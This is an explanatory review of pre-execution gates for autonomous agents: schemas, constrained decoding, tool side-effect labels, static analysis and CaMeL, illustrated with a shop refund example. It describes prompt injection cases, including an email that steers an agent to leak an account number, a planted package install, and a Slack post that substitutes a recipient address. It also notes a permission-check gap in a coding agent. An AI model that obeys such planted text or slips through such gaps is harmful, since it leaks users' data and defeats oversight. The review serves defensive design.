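# Dry runs, schemas and static checks as pre-execution gates for autonomous agents

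## What a pre-execution gate is and what it can see

A pre-execution gate checks an action proposed by an AI agent before it is carried out. The action might be a command to delete a file or an instruction to pay out money, and the gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to someone else to decide. Operating systems have long used such checks to decide whether a program may open a file. They now have a new use with AI agents, which can edit code, query databases and send requests in the course of a task. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) notes that these tasks run for hundreds of steps without review.

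### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until the task is done. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, with stated arguments, to run a function or command or to use an API (the set of requests that a program accepts from other software). Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a 48-euro kettle from order A1182 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent might call a tool to look up the order, read the record, and then call a refund tool with the order number and the amount. According to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), the software around the model in most current systems forwards such a call with little or no checking.

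The action here is the call. The state is what the relevant records hold at that moment, including the order's price and whether the shop has already refunded it. The effect is the change the action makes to the state. The distinction matters because the same action can have different effects. One refund call settles the complaint, while an identical call an hour later pays the customer twice. With a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, the effect can be hard to work out even when the state is known. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, starts from this difficulty and points out that running the command to find out what it does may already change the machine or leak data.

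### The gate as a function

Write *a* for the proposed call and *s* for the current state. A gate is then a function

g(a, s) ∈ {allow, refuse, ask}

where "ask" holds the call until an approver, either a person or a model, decides. The gate that Yuan and colleagues built has these three verdicts under the names allow, block and pending. A pending call pauses the whole agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer reads the tool's name, its arguments and the warning signs.

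The state has to record some of what the agent has already done. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a fixed limit on how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Each transfer can look harmless alone, so the gate needs a running total for every recipient. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) builds a gate from a state, a decision function that gives the verdict, and an update function that revises the state afterwards. Somebody has to choose what the update counts. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, counts an admitted attempt against the agent's quota even if the tool then fails and nobody knows the outcome.

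A gate can therefore examine the call and whatever part of the state its builders have connected to it. The verifier in Althoubi's *Look Before You Leap* (2026) inspects the text of an action and the local environment, such as the installed programs and the current file. It has no access to the model's intent and does not assess whether the intended change is good.

This narrow view has an advantage when outsiders try to mislead the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect it. The user's request and the planted text enter the model's context together, and the model does not reliably distinguish commands from data. Dongol describes a user, Alice, who asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent already has Alice's account number in memory, and the email contains an instruction to open a web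 address with that number in it. If the agent obeys, the attacker receives the number. In Dongol's remedy, the gate withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The model itself is unchanged and may still attempt the call, but the call fails. A task that needed the web after reading the email would also fail.

### Sandboxes, output filters, self-critique and audits

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Its purpose is confinement. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined this as letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing them. Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorisation, the decision about which effects to let out. The shop's agent needs access to the payment system to do its job, and a sandbox that allows refunds will allow one of 480 euros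 as well as one of 48.

Output filters check only text, so one might stop an agent from insulting a customer but can't stop it from making a payment. An agent's text is also poor evidence of its actions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites earlier research on agents whose refusals in text don't match what they execute through their tools.

In self-critique, the model rereads its own proposal for mistakes. Althoubi argues that models cannot reliably catch their own errors this way, and that repair begins only after an error has appeared. A model that has already taken in a planted instruction also carries it into the review. Some gates are similar because they use a second language model as the judge, but a call cannot run unless the gate approves it.

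Auditing happens after an action, so a log can help a shop find out who refunded 480 euros and why, but it cannot stop the refund. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses "mediation" to mean intercepting a request and evaluating it before the operating system carries it out, so that a denied operation never takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), sorts checks into those made before, during and after execution. Gates fall into the first two groups, since a gate may examine a whole plan before the agent starts or each call just before it runs.

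### Requirements on the check itself

The classical account of such a check comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

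- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism, since otherwise its verdicts mean nothing.
- The system always invokes it. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because there is otherwise no basis for believing that it works.

Anderson then applied these requirements to a contemporary commercial system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and it ran without that restriction, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

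Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the requirement of constant invocation into the principle of complete mediation, under which every access to every object must be checked for authority. They also advised being suspicious of any design that saves time by reusing the results of earlier checks, because the authority may have changed since. That advice applies to current designs such as *AgentBouncer*, which stores the decisions of its language-model judge for the rest of the agent's run and can extend a permission for one resource to everything beneath a parent resource.

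Agents make complete mediation difficult because they can write programs as well as call tools. A gate on the list of declared tools does not cover what a script does once the agent runs it. Hempel and colleagues therefore place the gate at the edge of a virtual machine, where tool calls and scripts both become file and network operations. The check adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. Anderson also demands a small mechanism, and nobody can verify a language model the way they can verify a short program. The design therefore keeps its language model outside the trusted core and uses it only to rule on effects that the written policy has not settled.

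### Safety and liveness

Even a gate that meets all of these requirements can enforce only certain rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor observes a single run, cannot look ahead, and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". Formally, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also breaks it.

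Schneider's example is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that a customer who has paid eventually receives the service. The monitor can never declare this rule broken, because the service might still arrive later, and halting the seller's program would hardly help the customer receive it. Likewise, a refund gate can prevent a refund above the order's price, but it cannot make the agent pay every valid claim.

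A deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties, though this may not be enough. If no customer may wait more than an hour, the rule is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot keep the hour from passing. Rules about information flow are difficult for a different reason. Whether a secret has leaked can depend on what the program would have done with a different secret, which a single run does not reveal. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies these limits to agents and concludes that their guardrails cannot enforce certain rules about the purpose of an action.

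Ray extends Schneider's result to irreversible tool calls. A gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can recognise, provided the factual questions in its rules are answered correctly. It cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it must allow or refuse each call immediately. A monitor that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives could enforce that rule. Hempel and colleagues use this difference by adding "defer" to their gate's verdicts. The gate applies a doubtful file change to a copy that only the agent can see, lets the agent continue, and decides before the change reaches the real files. Deferral fails when the agent needs an outside response to continue, because the gate must then either send or block the request.

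Schneider's limit applies to monitors that only watch a program run. It does not cover compilers and theorem provers, which analyse a program's text to learn about all of its possible runs. Schneider left open how much power this extra information gives them.

### Misses, false blocks and silent failures

A gate's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it admits, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it refuses. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero. Dongol observes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, so one has to check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. Ray proves that, for given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, as long as the gate's decisions do not alter what the agent proposes next. A cleverer rule or combination of judges cannot get below that minimum without new information.

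False blocks can keep an agent from finishing harmless tasks. Hempel and colleagues tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. The gate cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as with no gate. With a strict version that refused anything the policy could not confirm as safe, the agent completed only 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. Even a low rate of false blocks can add up. Yuan and colleagues report that their gate wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%, all of them legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would have about 120 of them blocked. The same gate missed none of 48 attacks, but these came from known categories, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new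 ones.

Misses that cause silent failures are worse than those that cause clean ones. Althoubi defines a clean failure as one where the action does not take effect and the agent learns of it, and a silent failure as one where the action takes a wrong effect and raises no error. For example, an agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file after its contents have shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success, and later steps build on the damaged file. How often silent failures happen depends heavily on the edit format, as Althoubi's experiments in the next section show.

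Builders must also decide what happens when the gate reaches no verdict, perhaps because it has crashed or does not recognise the tool. A gate fails open if it then admits the action, and fails closed if it refuses the action or sends it to an approver. The gate of Yuan and colleagues reads nested arguments down to 32 levels and treats anything deeper as suspicious, which is a way of failing closed. Althoubi's verifier admits a command when it can extract no list of options for the program, which is defensible because the tool guards against mistakes, not attackers. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured refusal as the default because users complain about wrongful refusals, which brings the fault to light, while wrongful admissions may continue unnoticed.

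### Irreversible actions

Pre-execution checks take time and sometimes block acceptable actions, so it would often be simpler to let the agent act and repair the damage afterwards. Whether the damage can be repaired depends on the action. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender deletes it. Even with private files, restoring yesterday's copy can erase a colleague's work from this morning. When exact restoration is impossible, compensation may still be possible, such as asking a customer to return an overpayment, but a refund or delete function does not necessarily undo every consequence.

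*Parallax* (2026), a design that saves a snapshot before each destructive action, acknowledges that snapshots cannot recall sent emails or requests to other companies' systems, so it relies more on checks beforehand. Such actions are not rare. Of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 203 are above the lowest risk class, and 115 of those are in the highest, which includes disclosure to outsiders. These classifications are judgments, and a reviewer who mostly approved an AI's suggestions agreed with the registry on only 75 of 148 tools, though most of the disagreements called for a higher class.

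The trade-off can be put in a formula. Let p be the probability that a call is harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate. Let H be the loss that remains after the best available repair, B the cost of a false block and c the cost of running the check. The gate is worth having when

p(1 − m)H > (1 − p)fB + c.

In an invented example, one call in a thousand overpays by 432 euros, the gate misses a tenth of these overpayments, and it wrongly blocks 1.2% of the other calls. If the money can't be recovered and the check costs almost nothing to run, the gate pays for itself as long as a false block costs less than about 32 euros. If the shop can recover the money for 20 euros of staff time, that limit drops to 1.50 euros. Irreversibility raises H, the loss from each overpayment that gets through, from 20 euros to 432.

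### The four refund cases

The sections that follow test each kind of gate on the same complaint, the broken 48-euro kettle in order A1182. The agent sends one of four refund calls:

1. The amount is the words "forty-eight" instead of a number.
2. The amount is 480 euros.
3. The amount is 48 euros, but on another valid order by the same customer.
4. The call is the correct refund, 48 euros on order A1182, but the customer's claim is false.

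A gate can detect the error in "forty-eight" from the call alone. To recognise 480 euros as wrong, it also needs the price of the order. A refund on the wrong order is harder to catch, because the order exists and belongs to the customer, and the payment may go through without an error. Such a silent failure would leave A1182 open to a second refund. The mistake can be found only by comparing the call with the customer's message.

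The call matches the message, the order and the price even though the claim is false. The refund should depend on the condition of the kettle, which neither the call nor the order record contains. *Agenra* describes a similar situation, in which a monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up an address but a compromised directory supplies the wrong one.

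## Schemas and type checks on tool calls

The simplest pre-execution gate checks a tool call against a schema, which lists the fields the call must have and the values each field may take. Tool builders usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON data. JSON is a text format of named fields and values, and most models write their tool calls in it. The check does not use the shop's records, so it is fast and always gives the same result for the same call.

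### A schema for the refund tool

The shop's refund tool might have this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A[0-9]{4}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500 },
    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "wrong_item"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
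}
```

The order number must be the letter A followed by four digits. The amount must be a number above 0 and no higher than 500, and the reason must be one of the three in the enumeration. The "required" line rejects a call that omits any of these fields, and the last line rejects any field the schema doesn't list. JSON Schema allows extra fields by default, which can hide a mistake. If the agent adds a field asking for payment in dollars and the tool ignores it, the shop pays in euros and nobody sees an error.

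Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets servers offer tools to any application that runs an agent. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the MCP specification, requires every tool to publish a schema for its inputs and the server to validate each call. If a value is out of range, the server returns an error that the model can use to correct the call and try again. Since July 2026, MCP has allowed tool builders to use any keyword in the current version of JSON Schema (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

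A schema enforces only the constraints its author put into it. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives an example from Google Calendar, where the description of one parameter states that a page of results can never exceed 250 entries. The schema sets no maximum, although JSON Schema could express one. The paper notes that such limits would have to be extracted from the prose before a program could enforce them.

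### Constrained decoding

Software can also enforce a schema earlier, while the model is writing the call. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the probabilities it assigns to every token in its vocabulary to choose the next one. In constrained decoding, software removes the tokens that would break the schema before each choice. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) compares two ways to do this. One turns the schema into a finite-state machine, which tracks the current position in the call and what may follow. The other compiles a grammar that marks each token as allowed or forbidden.

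Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, A the set of tokens allowed at this point, and P(A) their total probability. The software replaces p(t) with

p′(t) = p(t) / P(A) if t is in A, and 0 otherwise.

After the text `"amount":`, the model can generate a digit but not a quotation mark, so it cannot write the amount as "forty-eight". Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same effect for a booking tool, where the model might otherwise give the number of passengers as "two".

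Validation can instead check the call after the model has finished writing it. Yuan and colleagues' gate does this with policies written as JSON Schemas, which it compiles once and stores. A refused call leaves an error message, whereas constrained decoding leaves no trace of the mistake. This matters when P(A) is small, because the model was then strongly inclined to write something the schema forbids, perhaps because it had misunderstood the tool. Constrained decoding scales up the probability of whatever the schema allows, so a call that would have failed validation can become a well-formed call with the wrong number in it.

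Tools still need to validate their inputs when the model uses constrained decoding. Constrained decoding applies only to calls that the model writes directly, so a script written by the agent can still send the refund tool any arguments. It also tends to support only part of JSON Schema. AWS rejects schemas that use unsupported features, and it can take about 90 seconds to compile a new schema. Rules that depend on unsupported features need a later check.

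Constrained decoding has produced modest measured gains in correctness. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested several models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models already produced only well-formed calls, and constrained decoding changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. It raised Qwen3-8B's share of well-formed calls by 15.5 points and its share of correct calls by 5.5.

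The remaining errors are in the content of the calls. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists calls that satisfy the schema but contain a permitted value that is wrong for the request, or omit an optional argument that the model could have inferred. Small models may also perform worse when they have to follow a schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out intermediate steps, which a rigid format can interfere with.

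### Richer types, and where a type stops

"Number" and "string" are crude types because they don't specify units. The number 48 could mean euros or cents, and a tool that counts in cents would refund 48 cents for the kettle instead of 48 euros. In the MCP specification's example of a weather tool, the temperature is a plain number and only the description mentions Celsius. A stricter design makes the unit part of the type. Many programming languages let a developer define euros and cents as different types, so that the compiler rejects a program that passes one where the other belongs. This prevents confusion between parts of the program, but the model writes only digits. It can still put 48 in a field called "amount_in_cents" when the refund should be 48 euros, and the type check won't catch the error.

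If order numbers and customer numbers are both plain strings, an agent can swap them without violating the schema. Giving each kind of identifier its own prefix and pattern makes the swap detectable, but the check still can't catch an agent using the wrong order number, because all order numbers have the same type.

Types can express some preconditions. The refund tool could require a value of type "refundable order" that only the lookup tool can create, after checking that the order exists and that the shop has not yet refunded it. An agent that skipped the lookup would have no such value to pass to the refund tool. MCP's guidance describes a simpler version, in which a tool returns a reference to a shopping basket and later calls must include it. However, such a value can go out of date. If a clerk refunds the order a minute after the lookup, the agent still holds a value that marks the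 order as refundable.

A gate g(a, s) can use both the call and the state, but a schema check uses only the call. If the right verdict on the same call differs between two states, no schema can give the right verdict in both. For example, a schema can require a departure date in the proper format, but it can't check whether the date is in the future, because that depends on the day of the call.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes two failures in which every call is valid. In the first, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it, and the airline will not refund the flight. In the second, an agent pays an invoice, receives no confirmation, and pays again. A gate would need a running total to prevent the first failure and a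 record of earlier payments to prevent the second. Such checks belong in policies written as code.

### Side-effect labels

A schema describes what goes into a tool. A side-effect label describes what the tool may do to the world, which lets a gate treat looking up an order differently from refunding it. MCP has had four such labels since March 2025:

| Label | Meaning when true | Value if the author omits it |
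|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may be destructive, not merely additive | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | It deals with entities outside a closed domain | True |

An unlabelled tool gets the worst-case labels by default. In a post on the labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that an application might skip its confirmation dialog for a read-only tool from a trusted server and show a warning before running a destructive tool.

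Correct safety labels on tools can prevent wrong irreversible actions. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save time by running a guessed tool call before the model has confirmed it. In simulated streams of 400 calls, running every guess caused 124 wrong irreversible actions, and running only high-confidence guesses still caused 40. A gate that held back every tool labelled unsafe caused none, but it delayed about 41 correct calls. As Song and colleagues acknowledge, the zero follows directly from the design. It also depends on the labels being correct.

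An MCP label comes from whoever runs the server, and a dishonest operator can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the specification, applications should therefore not trust labels from untrusted servers. Honest developers can also disagree about what a label means. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the destructive label as marking irreversible actions. A refund adds a payment and overwrites nothing, so a developer could reasonably label a refund tool non-destructive under MCP's wording, even though the shop may never get the money back.

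Developers also sometimes describe their own tools inaccurately. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code and found mismatches in 9.93%. One of their illustrations is a weather tool that also records which city the user asked about. The study examined names, schemas and descriptions, not the four labels, but the same developers write the labels too.

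Many tool authors provide no labels. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found that 26.0% had none. That share is lower because a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled every one. Among the rest, 47.2% had no labels.

The applications often ignore the labels too. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default settings of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits. In 39 of them, a destructive label did not affect whether the user was asked for approval. Yao and colleagues then paired 25 of the applications with a sample of destructive tools. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without anyone's approval. If every application asked unless a label marked the tool as safe, this would fall to 5.4%, consisting of destructive tools wrongly labelled safe. But for harmless tools that their search had flagged as suspicious,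 the share of pairs in which the user must answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

### Checking shell commands

A program can also check the form of shell commands and code edits. Althoubi tested such checks on both, and specified the correct outcome of every trial before anything ran.

The command verifier makes three checks. It parses the command with the shell's own parser, without running it. It looks for the named program on the machine. Finally, it compares each option, such as the "-r" in "grep -r", with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual.

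The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. The 1,986 valid ones come from tldr, a collection of command examples that people write and maintain. Althoubi altered commands to create four kinds of invalid command, with 1,986 of each: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option. To avoid grading the verifier by its own assumptions, Althoubi confirmed that these were invalid using separate tests of the system's behaviour, called oracles.

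The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones. The option check caught 91.6% of the bad options and produced all 198 false alarms, each for a real option the software had failed to find in the help text. A typical check took about 2.5 milliseconds.

The verifier was certain to score perfectly on syntax errors and missing programs, because the oracles for those errors are the same two commands that the verifier runs. It caught half of the invalid commands because those two kinds make up exactly half of them, and a real agent's mistakes may be distributed differently. The false-alarm rate is better evidence, since people wrote the valid commands for another purpose.

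Althoubi reduced false alarms to 7.0% by ignoring options with one dash and several letters, which are often ambiguous. The detection rate stayed the same, but none of the benchmark's invalid commands contained an error of that form, so the benchmark could not have shown a loss. For practical use, Althoubi proposes blocking commands that fail the syntax or program check and only warning when the option check fails. Even the two exact checks can be wrong outside the benchmark, because the parser rejects unfinished fragments and the program lookup misses user-defined shortcuts.

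### Checking code edits

The other experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi first wrote the file that each edit should produce and then expressed the edit in several formats. Some formats locate the edit by quoting the existing code. A unified diff, for example, lists the lines to remove and add along with some unchanged lines around them. Other formats give line numbers or a function name. Althoubi then changed the files' indentation or added or deleted lines above the edit, as could happen if someone else changed a file after the agent had read it.

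| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly after a disturbance | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The rest failed cleanly. After a shift of just one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits by function name went wrong 12.7% of the time even in undisturbed files, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

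Quoting the code is not enough by itself. Exact quotation also failed silently in 2.0% of trials when Althoubi let the software use the first match it found instead of refusing when there were several. Approximate matching became much worse when an edit changed several places at once, failing silently 39.3% of the time.

Althoubi's remedy rejects quotations that are too short or that match in more than one place. It accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next best match by 0.20. It had one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the disturbed single-place edits, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching, so agents would have to retry often.

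### The form of an action

Whether a gate can catch a mistaken action depends on how the agent expresses it. For example, an agent can specify the same edit by line number or by quoting the lines to be replaced. With an edit such as "replace lines 40 to 52", the gate can check only that the file is long enough. If the edit quotes the old lines, the gate can compare them with the file, and a mismatch shows that the agent was wrong about what was there.

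The shop could apply this to its refund tool by requiring each call to name the item as well as the order. The tool could then reject a refund for a kettle on an order that contains only a toaster. This helps only if the agent takes the item from the customer's message. An agent that has already opened the wrong order may copy "toaster" from it, and the two fields will then match. The shop could also remove the amount from the call and have the tool look up the price. The agent could then no longer ask for 480 euros, but it also could not offer a partial refund. Both designs require the tool to read the order record, so they go beyond a pure schema check.

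Althoubi's verifier guards only against careless mistakes and does not assess intent, so a correctly written command to delete the wrong folder passes every check. The experiments do not measure how often agents make these mistakes, because almost all the errors were artificial. The only real model output was 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, all valid.

### The four refund cases

1. **"Forty-eight" in words.** The schema refuses the call because the amount is not a number. Constrained decoding would prevent the model from writing it at all, but would not guarantee that the number it wrote instead was 48.
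2. **480 euros.** The schema admits the call, since the amount is below the maximum of 500. A maximum of 100 would stop it, along with every legitimate refund for a more expensive product.
3. **The wrong order.** The schema admits the call. Both order numbers have the same form, and a more precise type for order numbers would accept both.
4. **The false claim.** The schema admits the call, which is identical to the one an honest customer's complaint would produce.

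## Static analysis of the code and plans an agent writes

A schema check examines one tool call at a time, but many agents can submit a whole program or plan for execution. A twenty-line script might look up the day's orders, pay the refunds that are due and email a report. The gate has to make one decision about the whole script, even though some steps depend on results that don't exist yet. Static analysis examines the program without running it and tries to work out what it could do in every possible run. If the analysis finds that the fourth step of a plan would break a rule, the gate can refuse the plan before any step runs.

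### Three ways to check a script

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to send the day's sales total to an accounting service, and the agent writes this Python script:

```python
key = open("payment.key").read()
prices = [order.price for order in todays_orders()]
total = sum(prices)
note = f"Total: {total}, ref: {key}"
requests.post("https://accounts.example", data=note)
```

The first line reads the secret key to the shop's payment system, and the last line sends it to another company.

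Pattern scanning searches the text for suspicious constructs, such as any call that posts data to the internet. It would flag the last line, but would do so even if the note contained only the total. Patterns also fail when the code takes a form their author did not foresee. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a March 2026 fault in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checked only the first part of a compound shell command against its list of forbidden commands.

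Data-flow analysis follows values from a source, such as a secret file, to a sink, such as a network call. In the example, it labels `key` as secret and `total` as public. The note combines the two, so it becomes secret as well, and the gate refuses the script because a secret reaches the network. If the agent removes the key from the note, the same analysis admits the script. Formally, the labels have an order, public ⊑ secret, and a value z computed from x and y receives their join, the stricter of the two labels:

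ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which analyses malicious add-ons for agents, names Semgrep as a tool for matching code patterns and FlowDroid as one for tracing data from source to sink across function boundaries.

The most demanding method is to prove a stated property. Someone writes the property as a formula, and a program called a prover tries to show that it holds in every run. For a refund script, the formula might be "amount ≤ price". If the script always refunds the smaller of the customer's claim and the price, the prover can show that the formula holds whatever those two amounts are.

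Type checkers prove simpler properties of the same sort. Zhou and colleagues have the agent write in Haskell, a programming language whose types record what a program may do to the outside world. In one test, the agent compiles bibliographies. A "trusted" type, like the "refundable order" type suggested for the shop, ensures that the agent can write an entry to the file only after looking it up in DBLP, a database of computer science papers. A program that invents an entry fails the type check and never runs. The agent made no errors in the authors, year or identifier of 925 citations, while an ordinary agent with web search made errors in 19 of 1,002.

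### Rice's theorem

No checker for programs in general can refuse every harmful program and admit every harmless one. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as "sends the key over the network", unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof turns any program P that only calculates into a new program that runs P and then sends the key. The new program leaks the key exactly when P finishes, so a perfect leak checker could tell whether any given P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

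Many individual programs are still easy to judge, including the five-line script. But a checker that takes any program as input and always gives a verdict must miss some bad programs, as pattern scanners do, block some good ones, or both. Refusing every program the checker cannot confirm as safe blocks some good ones. For example, if the script's note contained only the number of characters in the key, data-flow analysis would still label the note secret.

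The other option is to restrict the language, sometimes severely, until the question becomes decidable. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL, described below, accepts only a subset of Python in which the agent cannot define its own functions. The paper's alternative lets agents use the full Scala 3 language. Annotations declare which resources each value retains, and the compiler checks each piece of code against them separately. The compiler still has to reject code it cannot verify.

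Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no single approach that met all five of their criteria: catching every problem, allowing everything harmless, scaling to large problems, capturing the intended meaning and keeping the agent useful. There is also little research on checking the code that agents write. Another survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists only one paper in that category. In that paper's tests, the best pairing of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

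### Commands that run other files

A static check needs the text of the program, which a shell command often doesn't contain. The command `python report.py` gives only the program's file name. Its effect depends on what the file contains when the command runs, and the file may start other programs or download more code. A gate can analyse `report.py` too, but the same problem arises with every library the file loads. Someone may also change the file between the check and the run. Build commands have the same problem, because their effect depends on the workspace.

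*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a research paper with a planted instruction to install a software package. The install command contains the package's name but not its code. The paper concludes that a gate cannot reliably predict the effects of shell commands and should track them during execution. Its system runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and servers the command reads from. It holds back file changes until the command ends and blocks network requests that would break the rules on secret or untrusted data.

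They compared this with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it could not guarantee was safe. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work in a terminal, their system needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower.

### CaMeL

Programs that only call declared tools are easier to control than shell commands, because the builders know what each tool does. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses this to protect agents against planted instructions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

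1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the emails or web pages involved, and writes the whole plan as a restricted Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the plan. When a step needs information from untrusted text, a second model without any tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. Every value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
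4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to remind Bob of a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. An attacker who posts instructions in the channel cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads the post. But the post might still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The labels show that the address came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message. The policy also blocks the message when the address is correct.

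The guarantee also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Defences of this kind do not protect against a planning model that misunderstands the request.

### The cost in completed tasks

In the original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its main configuration, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports these figures and a loss in task completion of 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

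Later tests found lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The adapter that connected CaMeL to the benchmark may account for some of the failures. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small Claude model, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Of the failures in their test, 22 were unrelated to security because the plans would not have accomplished the task under either of the systems they compared.

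Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL with four 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 tasks in the office chat program Slack. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks, depending on the model. With the policies off but the two-model design still in place, it completed 13 to 17, so most of the loss in task completion on these tasks came from the policies. Their own Haskell system completed 8 to 10 with policies on.

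Current models may not need this protection. In the same experiments, all four models resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks even without policies. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a worst case for their own system by making the model that reads untrusted text obey the planted instructions. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies therefore protect against attacks that get past the model.

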